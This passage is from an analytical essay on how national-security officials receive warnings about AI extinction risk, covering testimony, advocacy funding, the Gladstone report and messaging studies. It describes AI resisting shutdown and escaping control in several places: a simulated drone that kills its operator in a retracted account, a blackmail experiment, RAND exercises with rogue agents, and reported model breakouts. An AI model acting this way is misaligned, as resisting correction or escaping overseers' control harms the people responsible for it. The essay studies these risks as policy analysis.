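CBS opened its story with Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. It named Admiral Mullen and former national security adviser Rice much further down, in a sentence that began with a co-founder of Apple and the billionaire Richard Branson. The organizers wanted a wide range of signatories, partly to reach President Trump's supporters. But to an officer who grades sources, a thousand names gathered by one campaign group are weaker evidence than a few judgments reached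 separately.

### Mark Beall before Congress

Mark Beall was the Pentagon's first director of AI policy, at the Joint AI Center, and now lobbies Congress for the AI Policy Network. On 25 June 2025 he testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In his written statement, Beall (2025) described two races with China. One was for commercial and military advantage, and he thought America could win it. The other was toward superintelligence, and he wrote that it "cannot be won – only survived".

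He softened much of this when he spoke, as the transcript in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) shows.

| Written statement | Spoken testimony |
|---|---|
| It is not hyperbole to speak of an existential crisis | It might not be hyperbole to speak of a crisis |
| Nobel laureates agree that there is an existential risk | Nobel laureates warn of possible catastrophe from AI that people may lose control of |
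| Nobody can win the superintelligence race | Left out of his opening remarks |
| The United States may need a treaty | The United States must consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seems imminent |

Beall also told the committee that the country could not afford to be "doomers". He asked for a classified program to test AI for loss of control and for a military "twice as lethal at half the cost".

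Members of both parties took Beall seriously. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, using the word "existential" that Beall had left out. She asked whether a loss of control in any country could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked where the red line was. Beall placed it at the point where an AI system could build its own successors, and Moran agreed. But Johnson then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow America down, and Moran ended by repeating that the country had to win the race.

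Other testimony and remarks at the hearing could have caused the same alarm. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and called its story of rogue AI a wake-up call, so science fiction helped the argument here. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who testified beside Beall, described the company's blackmail experiment, and two members questioned him about that test or a similar one.

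Beall's background may have protected him from questions about conflicts of interest. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic handled such conflicts, given its staff's past roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. She asked Beall about Chinese espionage, and nobody on the committee asked who paid for his group. However, Hinson may have treated the two men differently because Clark's company had a product to sell, rather than because Beall had worked at the Pentagon.

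Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, reached the opposite conclusion. He told the same committee that he worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong.

### The advocacy groups and their letters

The committee could have learned who funded Beall's group from the group's own fundraising appeals. In 2025, Starr reported in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying* that the group had received $629,000 in 12 months, all from individual donors. Beall is also president of a sister organization, the AI Policy Institute. According to its appeal on Manifund, the institute received two grants worth about $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

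Brad Carson, a former congressman who was general counsel and later under secretary of the Army, has closer financial ties to effective altruism. He co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and Carson himself among the group's donors. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years. An official who discounts the Horizon fellows because of their funding would also have to discount a former Army under secretary to be consistent. ARI at least names its donors, and it takes no money from for-profit companies.

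On 3 June 2026, Carson, Beall and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wrote to the House and Senate armed services committees. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they asked Congress to require that a human approve any AI-assisted decision to kill. They objected that the Pentagon's directive does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it calls for, and that officials can rewrite it without a vote. They quoted Vice President Vance, who had told Air Force cadets a week earlier that humans must make life-and-death decisions. They did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's press release, *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*, listed Carson's and Beall's former positions alongside their current ones.

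Carson and Steinhauser signed a second letter on 30 July, this time to President Trump, about the breakout of an OpenAI model a week earlier. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, they and 13 others called the incident a "warning shot" and asked for an investigation supported by independent auditors, but did not mention extinction. The signatories included Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book about human extinction, but not Beall.

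### The former officials who defended Anthropic

After Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, more than two dozen former officials, academics and technology experts defended the company in a letter to Congress. They included former CIA director Michael Hayden, retired Vice Admiral Donald Arthur and former deputy assistant secretary of defense Diana Banks Thompson, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*. The signatories argued that such designations are meant to keep out foreign adversaries and that Hegseth was misusing his authority against an American company. They also defended limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as mainstream positions grounded in the laws of war and the Fourth Amendment.

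The letter signed by Hayden and others defended Anthropic's rights and two limits on how governments use AI. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is absurd could have signed it, so it is not evidence that the signatories accept the extinction-risk argument. It does show that some people with defense or intelligence backgrounds were willing to side with Anthropic in public despite Hegseth's insult about effective altruism, though people who have left government are harder for a defense secretary to punish.

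### Colonel Hamilton's drone

As the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, Colonel Tucker Hamilton was almost ideally qualified to warn about AI. In May 2023 he spoke to people from the armed services industry, academia and the media at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted in part, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving final approval. The drone had learned in training to prefer destroying the missiles. The operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. In the next part of the story, as Aviacionline reported it, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to call it off.

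The society published Hamilton's account under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", according to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*. The defense trade press, including Defence Connect in *Skynet goes rogue*, repeated it as a real test. The Air Force then denied that the test had taken place. A day later the society announced that Hamilton had retracted his account, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. Hamilton said he "misspoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces the correction, in which he said "We've never run that experiment" and added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

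Hamilton had a point about the reasoning. A machine rewarded only for destroying targets has an incentive to remove whatever stops it, which is the first step of the extinction-risk argument applied to a single weapon. But people can follow that reasoning without relying on his expertise. His position added only apparent evidence that the Air Force had seen this happen, and he withdrew that claim.

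The damage was probably greater because he seemed to be reporting a test. Officials who distrust scenarios should be able to trust test results, but this one, from the officer responsible, turned out to be a story. His rank also helped the error spread, since a trade journalist has less reason to doubt a serving chief of testing than to doubt an activist. It is unknown how many officers became more skeptical as a result, but any who did would have had some reason to question the first reports of real breakouts three years later.

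### The Gladstone report

The State Department funded a study that made the extinction-risk argument, but this did little for the argument's reputation. In late 2022 the department's nonproliferation bureau commissioned a $250,000 study of AI risks from Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm founded the year before. Beall wrote the report with Edouard and Jeremie Harris, after interviews with more than 200 people in government, AI companies and research. They published it in March 2024 and warned that, at worst, the most advanced AI could be an "extinction-level threat" to humanity.

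The department had paid for the report but quickly distanced itself from the findings. An official told CNN, in a story carried by KRDO, that the report did not represent the views of the US government.

Critics attacked the report's method and its authors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told VentureBeat that a post on X summed up his view. One commenter under that post wrote that a Twitter poll would produce more representative data. This criticism is fair if the interviews were meant to measure expert opinion, but less so if they were meant to collect warnings from inside the companies. Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out that Edouard Harris had once called the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips, "a very deep and interesting question", but his remark has no bearing on whether the report was right.

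The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* made all three associations within days. It described Harris's posts on the online forum LessWrong, his past work with MIRI and effective altruism's links to Bankman-Fried. It also said that these "ideologues" expected AI to become conscious and wipe out humanity, the same confusion with Skynet that appeared in The Cipher Brief's column about Musk.

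Beall made the report easier to criticize. On the day it came out, he launched a super PAC for AI safety, which he believed was the first of its kind, and he planned to raise millions of dollars for it. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that Gladstone had nothing to do with the PAC and no ties to any organization with a stake in the findings. Even so, readers trained to ask about motives would notice that a co-author of a supposedly neutral assessment was already raising money to campaign on its subject.

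Some reactions to the report were hostile, but David Bader, who directs a data science institute in New Jersey, found many real threats in it as well as "a lot of hype", according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

### Henry Kissinger and a critic

The diplomat Henry Kissinger's last book, published after his death, was about AI. His co-authors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes their prediction that "a security dilemma of existential nature awaits". A security dilemma arises when one country's attempts to protect itself make others feel less safe. They feared that humanity would either "lose control of an existential race among multiple actors" or be dominated by the winner. This is chiefly a warning about rival governments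 rather than about losing control of a machine, though losing control of the race could lead to that too.

Jon Lindsay, who teaches international affairs and cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, wrote his essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. He called talk about human-level AI eschatological, meaning that it resembles religious prophecy about the end of the world. He accused Kissinger and his co-authors of contradicting themselves, and noted that a logician can derive anything from a contradiction. He said they expected AI both to determine world order and to destabilize it, and both to make intelligence reports untrustworthy and to make killing precise.

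The accusation is weaker than it sounds. The same technology can make forged evidence common and missiles accurate, and predicting that one of two bad futures will occur is not a contradiction. Comparing the argument to religion, like comparing it to *The Terminator*, does not refute it, because a claim can sound like prophecy and still be true. Lindsay is more persuasive about motives. AI companies and defense contractors can both make money from stories about superintelligence, and he thinks such stories distract officials from ordinary problems such as overconfidence in automated systems. He also argued that computers do not care about anything, so people will still have to make the judgments that war requires. But the extinction-risk argument does not depend on machines caring, and the models that attacked real systems in the summer of 2026 did so whether or not they cared about anything.

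Lindsay did not defer to Kissinger despite his fame, and treated his interest in AI as a sign of how far the excitement had spread. Lindsay put the chance of human-level AI by 2041 at about zero. If a listener gives a claim a one in 10,000 chance of being true, then hears a warning that is 10 times as likely to be given if the claim is true as if it is false, the listener's estimate rises to only about one in 1,000. With someone that skeptical, a distinguished believer may hurt his own reputation more than he helps the claim.

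### Four explanations for a better hearing

Beall had the same Pentagon background in March 2024, when critics treated his report as the work of doomers, and in June 2025, when members of both parties engaged with his warning. His background therefore cannot explain the change, though the comparison is rough. By 2025 he was making a milder claim, at least aloud, to a committee already worried about China, and he had parted from the co-author whose online history had attracted so much attention.

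In the meantime, the Chinese company DeepSeek had also released a model that Beall called "our Sputnik moment", and Anthropic had disclosed its blackmail test. In an appeal for donations, the AI Policy Institute claims substantial credit for getting more than 30 members of Congress to publicly discuss superintelligence or related dangers without dismissing them, but these events could have persuaded those members without any lobbying. Similarly, Trump's September accord with AI companies included audits, but it followed months of alarm about Mythos and the breakouts, so nobody can tell whether the July letter contributed.

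Credentials probably help most on subjects the speaker knows at first hand. Shanahan's comments on testing are the clearest example, and in the climate experiments, military leaders also persuaded people mainly about national security. It is harder to separate the effect of credentials from the effect of making a milder claim, because most of these former officials asked for tests, audits or human approval, which a colleague can support without believing that AI could cause extinction. Wolfsthal accepted the stronger claim about extinction, but there is little evidence of how other professionals reacted to him.

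Private access may matter as much as rank. The AI Policy Network held more than two dozen private events with members of Congress in a year, usually dinners, lasting one to three hours. At such events, politicians can ask naive questions without a reporter listening, and advocates have time to answer them. Soares, who never held a senior security post, reports that many frank conversations in Washington have gone encouragingly well. If so, advocates without high rank can succeed in long private talks. However, both accounts come from people describing their own success, and politicians who accept such invitations may already be interested.

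The former officials who warn publicly about AI are also a biased sample, because those who think the danger absurd seldom write letters about it and aren't asked to endorse books. If advocates sent a manuscript to 200 former officials and only 3 percent were willing to praise it, they would still have six impressive names to print. Public endorsements can therefore overstate support. They can also understate it, since MIRI reported that many people in Congress and the executive branch declined to comment publicly on the book, often after praising it in private. Nearly everyone in these cases had left government before speaking, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a serving colonel or diplomat who gave the same warning.

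## Speaking of extinction or speaking of security

Many of the former officials who have warned about AI did not mention extinction. People who accept the whole extinction-risk argument disagree about whether to follow their example. Some think anyone who believes AI could kill everyone should say so to a colonel or a diplomat. Others would use national security terms, such as system failure, loss of command or insider threat, much as campaigners against killer robots spoke to governments about "meaningful human control".

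### The case for plain speech

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues for speaking plainly about AI danger in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they may treat the fear as shameful if the speaker sounds ashamed of it, and are more likely to respond seriously if the speaker presents the danger as an obvious, serious threat.

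Soares also thinks that mild proposals arouse suspicion. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required AI companies to do roughly one thing, which was to file annual safety reports. Soares asked why anyone who expected everybody to die would settle for annual reports. In his view, politicians saw nothing about extinction in the bill and took it for an attempt to burden an ordinary young industry.

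At one dinner with an elected official, Soares urged the other guests to say what they really believed, but they still presented their fears as a familiar security threat. The boldest remark anyone made was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could begin in as little as three years.

Soares's evidence about security professionals comes from the responses to his book with Yudkowsky. He recalls asking about seven of them for comments. Five praised the book strongly, Shanahan gave his qualified statement, and one had no time. The endorsements were therefore not a few replies to a mass mailing. But Soares does not explain how he and Yudkowsky chose the seven, and only Wolfsthal plainly accepted the book's conclusion. Soares was also promoting the book, and the essay asks readers to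 preorder it.

The campaign group ControlAI has tried plain speech on a larger scale. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three then publicly supported the group's campaign, she writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. People had told the group at the outset that lawmakers would never sign anything so strongly worded. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) gives the share as about one in two. By May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to lgonza's Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

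The text the politicians signed is less direct than the briefings. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction. The signatories themselves claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask for binding regulation. A politician could sign this without personally expecting anyone to die. ControlAI's results are therefore evidence for mixing the language of extinction with the language of security.

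ControlAI's briefings also owe some of their effect to the authority of other people. García Martínez found that the claim "AI poses an extinction risk" alone prompts the question "How so?", which an adviser from a campaign group is poorly placed to answer. ControlAI's briefers therefore start by handing lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction and letting them read who signed it. Nobody can tell how much of the effect comes from the statement's wording and how much from its signatories.

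All these figures come from advocates. Lgonza disclosed belonging to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The success rates include only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and the 125 signatories are about 9 percent of all British parliamentarians, including those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Between 80 and 85 percent of the politicians García Martínez met were only somewhat familiar with AI, so they resembled the officials that practitioners in the IST survey complained about more than the practitioners themselves. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, and lgonza found a record of only about one meeting with a minister.

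Some evidence of readiness comes from outside advocacy. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Representative Min's website, describes an April 2026 congressional subcommittee roundtable on AI's potential that "took a turn toward the existential" as members aired their fears. But these were politicians too, and some were talking about chatbots and pornography.

### The case for the profession's terms

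Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, showed what a translation can look like in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), his testimony to a Senate armed services subcommittee. It drew on a paper of the same name that he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million excellent programmers. He then described five problems that AI with human-level or greater abilities might cause:

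1. A country might suddenly acquire a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to disable an enemy's cyber forces in one strike.
2. The balance of power might shift toward the countries that adopt AI best.
3. Nonexperts might learn to make dangerous weapons.
4. AI systems might become independent actors on the world stage.
5. Countries might blunder into conflict while racing for the technology.

Loss of control comes under the fourth problem. Mitre described a system that breaks out onto the internet, acts against its designers' intentions and resists being turned off because shutdown would interfere with its objectives. This description covers most of the first step of the extinction-risk argument, and Mitre gave it in one paragraph without mentioning extinction.

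An official can plan for a system that resists shutdown without first deciding whether humanity might die out. A claim about such a system also comes closer to meeting Khlaaf and Myers West's demand for failures that engineers can define and test.

RAND went further in a series of exercises in spring 2025, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Players acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading around the world. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

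Above all, the players wanted to know who was responsible. An attack by China would call for military preparations around Taiwan, but a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and they doubted the United States could do both. They also wanted faster analysis of AI models, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. The organizers had put the idea that AI might escape in the script, so no one had to defend it. That made the discussion possible, but it also means the exercises cannot show whether the players believed AI might escape.

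Translation does not remove questions about funding, since Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn are among the donors behind these exercises.

### The renamed institutes

Two governments changed their vocabulary in 2025. On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

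Kyle's examples all involve misuse, but he had not dropped loss of control as a concern. In a statement to Parliament, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In Munich he had called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic. The institute kept working on the problem under its new name, as its later briefing of Burnham shows.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in a statement titled "pro-innovation, pro-science" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). CIO Dive reported his complaint that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". The center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's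 *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). His examples did not include loss of control, although the breakouts of summer 2026 have strengthened the case for calling it demonstrable.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Speaking for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the American institute's core mission in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk toward speed and competition. AI Now thought the British institute's partnership with a defense laboratory signaled a move toward military use of advanced AI, which it considered risky in itself. The renamings show which word the two governments preferred, but they are not evidence that security officials find warnings that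 use it more believable.

### One claim in two vocabularies

An advocate who wanted to speak plainly to a defense official might put the argument like this:

> AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, and nobody knows how to give such systems the goals we intend. They could resist correction, escape our control and kill everyone. Governments should stop companies from building them until someone can show that it is safe.

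A translated version might run:

> An AI agent on a military network may pursue its task in ways its commander did not intend, hide this from its operators, and resist shutdown. The military should treat it as an insider threat, limit its access, record its actions, and, before putting it into service, test whether operators can stop it.

| Part of the argument | What happens in translation |
|---|---|
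| The system acts against its operators' intentions and resists correction | Stays |
| Someone must test the system first | Stays, and becomes more specific |
| The danger begins in a company's laboratory | Moves to a military network |
| Everyone could die | Disappears |
| Companies should stop building such systems for now | Disappears |

The models that attacked real computers in July and August 2026 were still in testing, so a check before military deployment would have come too late.

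Calling AI an "insider threat" also suggests a remedy. An agency that worries about disloyal employees vets and monitors them, but it keeps hiring. An official who thinks of AI this way will probably want better monitoring and see no reason to slow AI development. The comparison also understates the danger, since an AI system, unlike an employee, could copy itself onto thousands of computers.

A more careful translation into security terms can preserve the scale of the harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts incidents into three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but falls below the threshold that American agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. Someone using these categories could describe the failure on the military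 network as a deviation and then explain how a more capable system might produce strict loss of control.

Security language can also justify stronger measures than testing. In March 2026, with ControlAI's help, British members of Parliament proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency", and would require a report on possible causes, including superintelligence. Supporters can justify such a power without using the word "extinction". But the power would apply only once an emergency was likely, which falls short of the worldwide ban on developing superintelligence that ControlAI wants.

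### Evidence on wording

In October 2025, researchers tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults. Fifteen times, they showed each person four messages chosen at random and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and that messages about existential risk scored lowest.

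Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that reminders of death make people defensive and that extinction is too remote from personal experience. They were looking for messages that would get people to sign petitions or contact their representatives, so a low score does not show that people disbelieved the message. The method also measures only relative appeal, so one of the six themes would rank last even if all six were excellent.

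Three messages are a small sample of a whole theme. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, pulled down the average for mental health. Differently written messages about extinction might have done better or worse. The abstract also overstates the result by ranking existential risk last in every demographic group, when it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers work in advocacy and communications, and the two lead authors belong to the Seismic Foundation, which already favored talking about everyday harms.

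Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This may be the most relevant result for national security professionals, and it gives some support for security language, though the messages concerned misuse. Military planners also think about mass death as part of their work, so talk of extinction may repel them less than it repels other people, but the test did not sample them separately.

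*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) examined a live argument instead of a slogan. On 11 March 2026, Soares argued for about 13 minutes at Harvard that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. He then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers were matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

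| How much people had heard of the argument | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 percent | 0 percent | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 percent | 10 percent | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 percent | 3 percent | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 percent | 20 percent | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it before. Newcomers clearly moved toward concern, much more than people who already knew the argument well. The fall among the experts was two people and could easily be chance. The experts also rated themselves after the talk.

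The audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the typical attendee already thought the danger about as likely as not. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results. Some who answered may have felt pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard, even anonymously. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up survey weeks later. Soares, whose talk was being studied, also co-wrote the paper.

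If the pattern holds for officials, a plain talk would do more for someone new to the subject than for the specialists in the IST survey. This is a guess, because neither study sampled national security professionals. The studies also didn't compare the two vocabularies on the same claim. A proper test would reverse the messenger experiment by keeping the same signature on a warning about loss of control and changing only the words.

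### What plain speech can cost

The obvious dangers of speaking plainly about extinction are ridicule and lost access, and some advocates are more exposed to them than others. Soares can repeat his view around Washington without risking a promotion, but a serving officer who did so might not be invited to brief the general again. Advocates who speak plainly also tend to ask for a ban, which a colonel has no power to grant, though the colonel may be able to order a test.

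In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that people have learned to ignore appeals to a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares agreed that such appeals do damage but said that speakers who think the danger is large should say so. Another reader pointed out that treating a disputed belief as obvious can make listeners feel that the speaker thinks they are idiots, and preferred to state the concern plainly while admitting which parts are not obvious. That advice suits analysts, whose rules require them to explain how sure they are.

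Readers also argued about SB 1047. One thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. Soares recalled telling the bill's drafters much the same, but he thought a bill openly about extinction would have improved the public debate even if it failed. An advocate who wants a particular clause in this year's defense bill has good reason to prefer wording that is more likely to pass.

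### What translation can cost

Presenting extinction risk as a security problem can win agreement that the problem exists without winning support for the remedy. Mitre wanted the government to prepare for loss of control, but in the video of his testimony he first advised it to look for military uses of AI, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and to get the technology into operators' hands. This advice follows from his list of five problems, because whoever adopts AI soonest gains an advantage on the first two. Mitre knew of the tension, and the research firm NSI (2025) reported his warning that progress on one problem could worsen another. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) combines the two aims, urging steps to "mitigate risks and turbocharge U.S. competitiveness".

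Some professional terms can even lead officials to the opposite conclusion from the one an advocate intended. At the April roundtable, Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action on "moral" grounds. Judge Katsas had a similar worry about overly constrained models. If an advocate used "loss of command" to argue for caution, an official with that fear could hear a complaint about models that refuse orders, and ask for one with fewer restrictions.

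The other problem arises when listeners discover what the speaker really thinks. Soares warned in the LessWrong discussion that talking only about bioweapons "spends down future credibility", because the advocate may have to come back a year later and explain that everyone could die. He gave no example of an official who had lost trust in an advocate for this reason, and nobody seems to have held it against Beall that his spoken testimony was milder than his written statement. But Lutnick's complaint about regulation in the guise of national security shows that people in government already suspect that security arguments can be a cover for other aims.

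A speaker's warnings could lose much of their force if listeners discover that the speaker picks whichever argument will work. In the earlier illustration, a reticent official with a 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm raised a listener's estimate from 2 to about 17 percent. If the listener made this discovery about the official and now put the chance of a false alarm at 25 percent, the same warning would raise the estimate to only about 4 percent.

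An advocate can avoid most of this disadvantage by stating the full view once, briefly, and then discussing the part that the official can act on. Soares allows for this in a footnote, where he suggests telling a senator that agreement isn't necessary, offering to explain the reasons at any time, and working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. An advocate could say the same to a colonel and spend the rest of the meeting on shutdown tests. This works less well for advocates who want only a halt, since they have no smaller request to discuss.
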